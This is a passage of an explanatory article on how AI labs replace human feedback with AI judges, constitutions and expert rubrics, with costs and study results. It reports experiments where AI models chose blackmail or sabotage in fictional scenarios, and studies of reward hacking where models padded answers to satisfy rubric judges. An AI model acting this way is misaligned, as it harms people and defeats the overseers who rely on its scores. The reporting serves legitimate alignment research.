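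Each training example pairs the original question with the rewritten answer and omits the criticism. The researchers repeated the cycle of criticism and rewriting four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a fresh model on the revisions. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers so that the model would stay useful.

The model's first revision usually removed most of the harm from its answer, but its criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models revised almost as well without writing a criticism first. The researchers kept the criticisms anyway because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

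The second stage is RLAIF. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and the researchers give a separate judge model the conversation, one of the principles, and the answers labelled A and B. One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers record the probability the judge assigns to each letter, train a reward model on these probabilities, and then continue as in RLHF.

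People still supplied about 43% of the labels. The reward model learned from 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, which people had labelled, and 182,831 about harm, which a model had labelled. People also wrote the worked examples that showed the model how to criticise and revise its answers, and 42,496 of the harmful prompts. They wrote the principles too, which the researchers admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. Anthropic had less need to show people disturbing material, which it later listed among the method's benefits.

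In tests, raters found the new assistant less harmful than an older one trained on human labels about harm, with little loss of helpfulness. It was almost never evasive. But the comparison slightly favored the new assistant, because the researchers had told the test raters to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The people who labelled the older assistant's training data had no such instruction. Human labels collected under the same instruction might have narrowed the gap.

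The best practical argument for the method is that a lab can change the feedback by editing a few written principles. When Anthropic changed its mind about evasiveness, its human labels were out of date, but it could edit the principles and relabel every pair with a judge model. Too much training also made the assistant preachy and prone to stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers reworded the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

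The test raters worked for Surge AI, so this early experiment in replacing human feedback still relied on a data vendor for its evaluation.

### From a judge's answer to a training label

Bai and colleagues had mixed human and AI labels in one reward model, so they couldn't tell how well AI labels would do alone. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested AI labels alone at Google on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies, and avoiding harmful ones. They trained one reward model on existing preference pairs with human labels, and another on the same pairs with labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model.

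The judge's prompt begins with instructions. The short version tells the model that it is an expert rater and must output 1 or 2 for the better summary. The long version resembles the guidelines that human raters receive, with definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage. A few worked examples may follow. The post and the two summaries come next, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=" so that the likely next token is a 1 or a 2.

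The researchers use the probabilities of those two tokens, which contain more information than the judge's choice alone. For example, if the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.42 and "2" a probability of 0.18, with the rest spread over other tokens, the researchers divide both by their sum, 0.60, to get 0.7 for the first summary and 0.3 for the second.

A judge may favour an answer because of where it appears, so the researchers ask twice and swap the order. Say the judge favours summary A at 0.7 when A comes first, but only at 0.5 when A comes second. The label is the average:

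(0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6 for A, and 0.4 for B

The reward model then learns to predict 0.6 for this pair. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that means a gap of about 0.41 between the two scores, because sigmoid(0.41) is about 0.6. If a rater had just chosen A, training would keep pushing the scores further apart. Bai and colleagues also found that graded labels worked much better than labels of only 0 or 1. The 0.6 measures how strongly this judge leans towards A given this prompt, not the share of people who would prefer A.

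With the best prompts, the judge agreed with the human label for 78% of the pairs of summaries, 69% of the pairs of replies compared for helpfulness and 72% of those compared for harmlessness. Earlier researchers had estimated that human raters of the summaries agree with each other 73–77% of the time. The 78% may overstate how well the judge compares with a person, because Lee and colleagues used only the pairs of summaries where the human rater had been highly confident, and those are probably easier.

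### How it compared with human feedback

The more important test was whether people liked the trained models' answers. Lee and colleagues asked human evaluators to rank answers from the model trained on AI feedback, the one trained on human feedback, and the starting model. Both trained models tended to write longer answers, which evaluators may favour, so the researchers also estimated the results for answers of equal length (shown in brackets).

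| Evaluators' judgement | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the starting model's | 71% (59%) | 73% (61%) |
| Helpful reply better than the starting model's | 63% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| Reply harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% (91%) | 76% (78%) |

The differences in the first two rows aren't statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained with AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, effectively a tie. The model trained with AI feedback did clearly better on harmlessness.

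The tie is surprising because the reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately. For helpful replies it was right 68% of the time, against 76% for the one trained on human labels. Apparently a reward model can be useful in training without matching raters as closely as possible. For summaries, combining both sets of labels worked no better than using human labels alone.

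These were small models doing fairly simple tasks. Lee and colleagues said that carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

They put the cost of an AI label at $0.06 and a human one at $0.67. The AI figure assumes two readings of an 830-token prompt, each followed by a 61-token explanation, at GPT-4's prices at the time:

2 × (830 × $0.03 / 1,000 + 61 × $0.06 / 1,000) ≈ $0.06

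The human figure comes from applying Google Cloud's price of about $0.11 per 50 words to the 304 words a rater would have to read. The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters, hiring experts or setting up the judge, and both prices date from 2023. PaLM 2 did the labelling in the experiments, so GPT-4's price is only a stand-in.

The lab no longer needed a person to label each training pair, but it still relied on people for other work. They had written the Reddit posts and the definitions of a good summary, and evaluators gave about 18,000 ratings to find out which models were better.

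### Scoring without a reward model

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. The judge reads a single answer and rates it from 1 to 10, and the researchers again use the probabilities instead of waiting for one number:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1. The researchers rescale this score to between −1 and 1 and use it directly as the reward.

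A reward model learns from answers that the language model gave before reinforcement learning began. As training changes those answers, the reward model has to score kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Having a general-purpose judge model score answers directly avoids this common problem, because the judge doesn't depend on the old answers. In a summary task, evaluators preferred a model trained on the judge's direct scores 60% of the time over one trained through a reward model, when both methods used a judge of the same size. But the judge has to run on every answer produced in training, so a large one can become expensive.

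Switching from comparisons to scores can change the feedback itself. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both for the same pairs of answers and reported that the scores disagreed with the direct comparison 60% of the time, for both human and AI judges. A lab that makes the switch may therefore train its model towards a different standard even if its guidelines stay the same.

### The 2024 critique

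Developers of open models took up AI feedback quickly and reported large gains. They usually trained a model on example answers from GPT-3.5, then on preference pairs judged by GPT-4, a stronger model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noted in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that the gains might have come from the switch to a more capable model, and that developers might have got them more simply by having GPT-4 write the example answers.

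The researchers tested this with one set of prompts and several base models. For the usual method, they trained each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then on GPT-4's judgments of answer pairs for the rest. This generally beat imitating GPT-3.5 alone, often by more than ten percentage points. But models that only imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better in every case. When GPT-4 both wrote the examples and judged the pairs, the feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude filled both roles.

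The test should have favoured feedback, because the same model, with the same prompt, judged both the training pairs and the final answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that feedback did poorly because a judge can only promote answers it is given. Their toy example has 100 possible answers, with the teacher's ranking around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Comparing the student's answers improves it, but hardly any of them are as good as the teacher's, so the student never reaches the teacher's level. Copying the teacher works better, even though the teacher is far from perfect.

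Copying may also take less computing, because a model that compares two answers has to process the prompt and both answers, which can take more computing than writing one.

None of this contradicts Lee and colleagues' finding that AI labels can train a model as well as human labels do. Sharma and colleagues didn't test human feedback, and they warned against applying their result to it. People who write answers at scale may put little effort into each one or lack the knowledge to write a good one. In that case, training on human comparisons can make a model's answers better than the human-written examples it learned from.

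The critique matters most to a developer that has a stronger model to copy. The leading labs often have no such model, and their rivals' terms may forbid copying. Feedback is still one of the main ways these labs can make a model better than the examples it was trained on.

### One model as writer and judge

A lab without a stronger model can use the model in training as its own judge. Lee and colleagues tried a version of this with direct scoring, in which a fixed copy of the starting model judged how helpful the replies were as the model trained. Evaluators still preferred the trained model to the starting one 66% of the time.

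Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the judge learn too. Their team, at Meta and New York University, trained a Llama 2 model on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers, plus 1,630 examples of how to evaluate one. It then went through this loop:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each.
3. The same model gives every answer a short justification and a score out of five, three times over, and the researchers average the scores.
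4. The best and worst answers become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. The researchers train the model on the pairs, and the improved version starts the next round.

They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) for the training, which adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model.

GPT-4 compared successive versions of the model. The second version beat the first in 55.5% of cases and lost in 11.7%, with ties in the rest. The third beat the second in 47.7% and lost in 12.5%. The model also became a somewhat better judge with each round, as its own evaluations agreed more with human rankings. But it made no progress in mathematics or logical reasoning. The researchers concluded that their method mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge, and they expected the gains to level off.

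The starting data relied on human judgement. The 3,200 examples were those people had ranked highest. A model wrote the justifications in the evaluation examples, but the researchers kept only the examples whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. Nobody labelled training data after that, although some of the authors compared answers as a check on GPT-4.

A more extreme version doesn't ask for a verdict at all. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives to an answer:

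reward = log P(answer | prompt)

If the model would produce answer A one time in a thousand and answer B one time in a million, A's reward is about 6.9 higher. The reward doesn't depend on whether A is right, so the method can only help if the answers the model is likely to produce also tend to be good. That seems to hold for some reasoning tasks, where this reward beat trained reward models in experiments the paper cites.

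### Judges that reason first

Yuan and colleagues' model had to justify its score before giving it. Lee and colleagues' judge could also reason first. It explained which summary was better and why, and the researchers added this explanation to the prompt before reading the probabilities of "1" and "2". With the short instructions, this raised agreement with people slightly, from 76.1% to 77.5% for summaries and from 67.8% to 69.1% for helpful replies. With the long instructions, reasoning made no difference for harmless replies.

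Reasoning also makes a judge more certain. Once it has written that response A is better, it gives A a probability close to 100%, even if the choice was close. Bai and colleagues crudely limited every label produced this way to between 40% and 60%. Without the limit, their assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

Another approach has the judge compare the answers with its own. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), researchers in Shanghai had the judge answer the question first, then criticise the other answers by reference to its own, and then choose between them. This let a fairly small Llama 2 model give useful feedback under a principle as vague as "best for humanity". People had to write very little, but such a short principle leaves the judge to make nearly every decision about what is good.

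### OpenAI's written specifications

OpenAI has instead written its standards out at length. Its paper *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes a method that scores answers against rules about safe behaviour and adds the result to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The resulting models were about as safe as ones trained with human feedback, and they wrongly refused fewer safe requests.

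In Constitutional AI, the principles affect the labels, but the assistant never has to learn the principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) teaches the company's safety policy to its reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI gives a model a prompt with the relevant part of the policy, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. A reward model that is also given the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn to recall the policy. The same reward model then scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning.

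People wrote the policies but not the example answers or the chains of thought. OpenAI had already trained the model to be helpful, without any safety data, so the method replaced human work on safety but not necessarily other human work.

OpenAI's broader standard is the Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have written parts of it, anyone at the company can propose changes, and many revisions came from public comments. OpenAI expects to need such a document even when its models are much more capable, because intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values. It also says that different behaviours need different training techniques and its models don't yet fully follow the document.

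A written standard hasn't made human feedback unnecessary at OpenAI. Six months after that article appeared, Project Lily's hundreds of contractors were still checking ChatGPT's tone, one of the subjects the Model Spec covers.

### Claude's current constitution

Anthropic used lists of separate principles until 21 January 2026, when it published a long document that explains its reasons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but keep a few absolute prohibitions. One rule they discuss is that Claude must always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. Having to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the user might teach Claude that protecting itself matters more than helping people.

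The model now writes training data as well as choosing between two answers. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations, to write answers that fit its values, and to rank possible answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such dataset, in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude drafts and improves a user's question, then drafts an answer. It reviews the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit.

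The researchers tested the results on fictional situations in which an AI could reach its goal through blackmail or sabotage. Leaving out the final rewrite raised the rate of bad behaviour from about 1% to 19%. Filtering with a judge model helped much less. Training Claude on about 10,000 examples that a judge had checked for good behaviour lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse, because that model was unreliable about such situations.

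These results fit Sharma and colleagues' critique, in which a strong model also helped more by writing good answers than by sorting existing ones. These results come from experiments on one kind of misbehaviour, mostly in older Claude models, so they don't show that rewriting is always better.

People supplied the constitution and the guidance for Claude's reviews. Amanda Askell wrote most of the constitution, Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of it, and other colleagues, outside experts and several Claude models contributed. This group is small compared with the workforce a vendor can provide. But a document that relies on judgement leaves more for the model to decide each time it ranks two answers, so its writers have less direct control over any single label.

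The constitution also doesn't show that Anthropic has stopped using human feedback. Kutasov and colleagues say that most of the data used to train Claude 4 to be helpful, honest and harmless in 2025 was standard RLHF data from chats. They don't say how many of the labels in that data came from people.

### Open models

AI feedback has spread beyond the companies that write these documents, but *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) still calls RLHF the dominant method for alignment.

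A developer can now download a capable model to use as a judge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) introduced two open-weight models that reveal their full chain of thought, so a developer who uses one as a judge can read the reasoning behind each verdict. Both models follow OpenAI's safety policies by default, and those policies are likely to influence the judge's labels unless the developer retrains it or gives it other instructions. In that case, people at OpenAI will have set part of the standard for the model the developer is training with those labels.

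## Why are people now paid to write rubrics?

A constitution covers general conduct, but a judge model that has to score a company valuation needs a rubric for that task. Labs pay people who do valuations to write the rubric. The expert writes the criteria once, and the judge model applies them to every answer from the model being trained.

### From criteria to a score

An answer either meets a criterion or doesn't, and the usual score is:

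score = sum of (weight × met) / sum of weights, where "met" is 1 or 0

Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for a memo on whether a former employee may join a competitor. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to applying the right state's law, 3 to spotting that the contract has expired, and 2 to recommending a next step. A memo that meets the first and third criteria scores (5 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7. The lab can also see that the memo missed the expired contract, which the label on a preference pair wouldn't show.

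A program can check whether code runs, but not whether legal advice is sound. To create tests for such work, labs spent billions of dollars on professionals who could write down what good work requires, according to 凤凰网. A judge model can answer a rubric question such as "Does the memo apply California law?" much more easily than "Is this good advice?" Rubrics can also help where an automatic check exists. Checking the final answer to a mathematics problem doesn't test the reasoning, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps.

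Once an expert has written a rubric, the lab can reuse it to score many answers. In one experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a small model on about 320 prompts, with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each. At each of 50 training steps, a judge model scored eight answers to each of 32 prompts, or 12,800 answers in all. The scoring took roughly 95,000 verdicts on individual criteria and cost about $12.

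Training a model on a task can cost far more than paying an expert to improve the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a model might soon use 500,000 tokens on each attempt at a task. At 64 attempts per training run and $15 per million tokens, one run would cost $480, and five runs would cost $2,400. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has an interest in this argument. But if its assumptions are roughly right, a lab can easily justify paying an expert a few hundred dollars to improve a task.

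People haven't stopped applying rubrics themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors use them to grade financial memos and legal briefs.

### How experts make a task

An expert often begins by looking for a request that current models can't handle, which Mercor calls a "stumper". This is partly because of how the models are trained. Researchers who train on rubrics commonly use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that has the model answer a prompt several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers score 0.9, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if they all score zero, so a useful task has to be hard but not impossible for the model.

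Finding a question that the model gets wrong takes time, because models fail at unexpected tasks. A model may solve advanced physics problems yet suggest a route that changes between two railway lines that never meet. Once the expert has found a question, they write an ideal answer and a rubric. Some projects also ask for the reasoning behind the ideal answer, written like a chatbot's internal monologue. Other workers then review the result. A screenwriter's account in Longreads (2026) describes typing rubrics into an online database and queuing on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer.

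Some tasks need a fictional company. According to 凤凰网, Mercor has teams of professionals role-play a business for days, producing at least 100 emails, presentations and forecasts. In one case, the fictional company was a mining firm deciding whether to move into data centres. A second team uses the documents to write hard questions, ideal answers and rubrics.

虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that rubrics for complicated jobs can run to 40 or 50 criteria, sometimes more than a hundred, and that the price rises with the length. In its example, a boss wants to meet someone in Shanghai next week and asks the model to arrange the trip. Software can confirm that the model sent an email, but the email may have gone to the wrong person, and the itinerary may not suit the boss. Old company records don't solve this problem, because they show what an employee did but seldom why.

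Vendors' deadlines can undermine the work. One retail specialist was trying to write requests for inventory dashboards that models couldn't handle. The time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, and she began asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her prompts too hard for them, so chatbots supplied some of the human expertise her client was paying for.

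### Training on rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether rubric scores make a good reward for training. All of them worked at the vendor Scale AI, which stood to gain from a positive result. They had OpenAI models write a rubric from the reference answer to each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. A small Qwen model then wrote 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

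One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric has 22 points, including 5 for the formula, 5 for the safe dose and 3 for using the patient's data correctly, plus a possible one-point penalty. Because the score is a weighted sum, an answer that recommended the dangerous 780 could still earn 8 points for the formula and the patient's data, a score of 0.36 before the penalty.

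In the most successful version, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score out of ten instead of using the sum. Training on these scores, rather than on scores out of ten given without a rubric, raised results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, worked less well than a rubric for each prompt. HealthBench's own rubrics are also mostly specific. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) counts 86% of their criteria as written for a single conversation.

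Gunjal and colleagues also compared physicians' rubrics with model-written ones, training on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score out of ten, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Score out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
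| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last two results are close enough to count as a tie. Reference answers were also much more useful as material for rubrics than as examples to imitate, which helps explain why labs want experts to provide more than ideal answers.

But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main tests, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have looked better than it was.

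### Answers that tick the boxes

A later Scale AI team looked for this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge, then had a panel of three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. In medical training with GPT-4o-mini, the share of these criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% early on to 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to give credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

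A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. The panel preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger judge to those of the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it compared the answers without them. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but reduced factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became much longer and contained more false claims.

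The likely cause is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics went to including something in the answer, and only 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out. An expert can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead. A model in training can therefore raise its score by adding facts, disclaimers and headings.

Models wrote the training rubrics, but having humans write them may not be enough to prevent this. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, 76.1% of the weight also rewards responses for what they include, and the researchers saw a similar pattern with those rubrics. They didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would help. Their panel also consisted of models, which may share some faults with the judges they were checking.

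Experts' criteria can also be badly worded. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a judge model flagged 29.6% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related test, for combining several requirements and 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. These rates depend heavily on which model does the flagging. But splitting the combined criteria and regrading the same answers changed scores on the affected conversations by up to 15.9 percentage points. The ranking of the six models tested didn't change, so the faults may matter little for comparing models. They could matter more in training, where the model learns from each answer's score.

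### When the tests are wrong

Automatic tests can also contain mistakes made by the people who wrote them. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of programming problems from open-source projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes all the tests. To create the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 problems, with three checking each one, and kept the 500 that seemed fair.

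*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details that the description didn't specify. One problem requires a tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention. A programmer who gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also require fixes for two others.

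OpenAI deliberately examined problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, even if all the others are sound. A lab that used such tests for training would withhold reward from correct code.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, identified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken. A separate review by engineers identified 249. The engineers were particularly likely to notice tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

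### Can models write the rubrics too?

If a model could write good rubrics, a lab would no longer need an expert to write each one. The least encouraging evidence comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by a team mainly from City University of Hong Kong and Tencent. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge. In many pairs, the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. People wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers.

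Seven judge models picked the better answer 47–60% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves, and 73–85% of the time with human-written ones. Guessing would give 50%. Having a model write up to 32 rubrics for a prompt barely helped. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75% of the time with two human-written criteria per prompt, compared with 58% with its own full rubrics.

One prompt asks for Java code that converts any database query from one language to another, which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric required the answer to say so and to define what the code can convert. The model-written rubric required particular software libraries and was written as if full conversion were possible, so the judge rejected an answer that admitted its limits and accepted one that claimed to convert any query. Correct rubrics didn't prevent every error, since judges sometimes found that an answer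 failed an essential criterion and chose it anyway.

Two differences between the studies may explain why *RubricBench* found a gap between human and model rubrics while Gunjal and colleagues found physicians and models tied. *RubricBench* contains unusually difficult pairs, and the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary ones. Its models also wrote their rubrics from the prompt alone, whereas Gunjal and colleagues' best model-written rubrics drew on a reference answer. Without a reference answer, their results depended on which model wrote the rubrics. OpenAI's o3-mini's rubrics led to a score of about 32%, but GPT-4o's led to 34.2%, close to the physicians' 34.8%.

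Newer methods give the model other kinds of help. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, have a model draft five rubrics and test them on answers from a strong model and a weak one. For each criterion they calculate:

edge = strong model's pass rate − weak model's pass rate

If the strong model's answers meet a criterion 80% of the time and the weak model's 30%, the criterion's edge is 0.5. The method keeps the draft with the highest average edge, adds criteria for faults the draft missed, and removes any criterion with an edge below −0.1. The resulting rubrics, made without human labels, agreed with expert ones 9% more closely than those from the best rival method, and training on them gave results 4.5% better than the strongest rival's.

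The researchers work for the vendor Handshake, and they still call expert rubrics the gold standard. They compared their method with other automatic methods, so its 9% lead doesn't mean that its rubrics are as good as an expert's. The edge also can't reveal a mistake that both models make equally often. Later steps in the method look for such mistakes, but they rely on a model to recognise them.

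Model-written rubrics sometimes work better in training than the alternatives. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with rubrics written by GPT-5 led to higher scores on two research benchmarks than training with the benchmarks' own criteria, even though those criteria matched the final test. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) reports that a small model trained to write and apply its own rubrics slightly outperformed one that relied on a much larger outside judge, though only on a synthetic task.

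Experts make mistakes that a model may avoid. In a blind review of finance rubrics for *FinAutoRubric* (2026), 3 of the 45 expert rubrics contained an error. One analyst liked that the model-written rubrics allowed small differences in figures, which the expert rubrics often didn't. But the model-written rubrics tended to check a calculation's inputs as a group, so they couldn't show which quarter's figure was wrong. Some allowed such a wide margin of error that they would accept a calculation based on the wrong number of days in the year.

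In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model's first rubrics for sections of scientific papers gave higher scores to a model's writing than to an expert's. These rubrics were long lists of claims and methods, so they rewarded sections that tried to summarise the whole paper and penalised experts for sensibly leaving things out. The researchers had the model revise its instructions for writing rubrics by comparing its scores with examples of expert work. By the fourth round, the rubrics favoured the experts. Nobody had to write a rubric for each section, but the model needed good human writing to learn from. A lab that automates rubrics this way may still have to buy examples of expert work.

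## How much cheaper is AI feedback?

According to Lambert, a human preference label in 2026 costs at least $1 and sometimes more than $10, while a label from a leading model costs less than a cent. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one, so labs had this reason to switch well before Scale's customers began to leave. But the cheaper labels may improve a model less. A fairer comparison is to spend the same amount on each kind of data and see which produces the better model.

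### The same budget for people and models

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison at the Georgia Institute of Technology in *Human or Synthetic?*. They trained three open base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) for two tasks, giving helpful replies and summarising Reddit posts. At each budget from $100 to $1,000, they trained some versions on human data and others on model-generated (synthetic) data. Every version first learned to imitate the preferred answers and then trained on the preference pairs with DPO. A judge model then compared each version's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's answer.

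The researchers used public datasets for the human data instead of hiring raters, and priced every example at $1.30. The main datasets were HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and TL;DR for summaries. For the synthetic data, a small model played a user with a randomly chosen persona, wrote the conversation or Reddit post, and produced two candidate answers. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, picked the better one. This cost $0.0102 per example for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries. At these prices, $100 buys 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic conversations.

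Synthetic data won easily at these budgets. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, and then the win rate levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate for helpfulness dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, and the share of its replies that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. One small model had written all the conversations, so adding more probably taught Olmo little new.

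Models barely improved when trained on $1,000 worth of human data from HelpSteer3. The researchers therefore also tested a $13,000 budget, enough for 10,000 examples. At that budget, HelpSteer3 beat the best result from synthetic data for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

In summarisation, human data never matched the results of synthetic data. Llama reached a 72% win rate with synthetic data and only 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, and its win rate fell from 41% to 20% with 230 human examples. It needed about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, to recover, and reached only 53% with $15,600 of human data.

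Combining the two kinds of data didn't help either. The researchers split $13,000 between human and synthetic data, with 95% to 99% going to human data, and nearly every mixture did worse than the better source alone. On summarization, Llama scored 52–56% with mixed data, lower than with either source alone. Because synthetic examples are cheap, they outnumbered human ones in nearly all the mixtures. In the helpfulness task, 5% of the budget bought about 64,000 synthetic conversations, while the other 95% bought 9,500 human examples. The experiment is therefore little evidence about using a small number of human labels where they would help most, which the researchers suggest as a next step.

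Some human data was not worth buying at any price. Training on the SHP dataset, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, eventually made all three models worse than they were before.

### How far to trust the comparison

The biggest problem is that models supplied the answers as well as the labels. Each model in training began by imitating thousands of answers from a model that others had already trained to follow instructions. Some or perhaps most of the gain may have come from this imitation, as it did when Sharma and colleagues trained models to imitate GPT-4's answers. The results apply to buying a complete dataset of answers and labels, and can't show how much a lab would gain by keeping its own model's answers and replacing only the raters.

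The human price is also uncertain. It comes from a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 to try to provoke harmful answers from a model, which is different work from comparing two answers. The researchers reached the same conclusions at prices from $1.00 to $1.60 a label. Experts cost far more. At $10 a label, the 10,000 examples would have cost $100,000 instead of $13,000.

Another model acted as the judge of which answers were better. Two of the researchers checked it on a small sample, each labelling 50 comparisons per task, and the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. For summaries, the judge's instructions also put brevity ahead of coverage, and models trained on synthetic data wrote much shorter summaries, averaging 92 tokens against 213 for those trained on human data. This could explain part of the gap in summarisation.

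The helpfulness test may have favoured synthetic data too. Its prompts came from an Anthropic dataset that the researchers also used as a template for the synthetic conversations. Those conversations averaged 180 tokens, while HelpSteer3's examples averaged 1,052. But human data from Anthropic's dataset did worse than HelpSteer3, so a close match to the test can't fully explain the synthetic data's result.

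All the models were small, and Banerjee and colleagues don't claim that the results would hold for the largest ones. A stronger model might write data that stays useful for longer. The budgets also leave out the cost of training, which is higher with 98,000 examples than with 769. Still, human data for helpfulness costs about 130 times as much as AI data, so the human price could be far off without changing which is better value for the first few hundred dollars.

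### Why the AI label could be cheaper still

Nearly all the money for synthetic data went on judging. For the helpfulness dataset, the judge read 957.73 million tokens at $0.29 per million and wrote 1,313.43 million at $0.59 per million:

957.73 × $0.29 + 1,313.43 × $0.59 ≈ $1,053

Writing the conversations and answers cost less than $16, which brought the total to $1,068. Judging cost so much because the researchers had the judge compare each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and used the majority verdict. With one vote per pair, each example would have cost:

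($1,053 / 32 + $16) / 105,128 examples ≈ $0.0005

At that price, a $1.30 human example costs more than 2,500 times as much as a synthetic one.

On average, 92% of the 32 votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, so a single vote would have produced the same label about 92% of the time. Collecting the other 31 votes made each example about 20 times as expensive.

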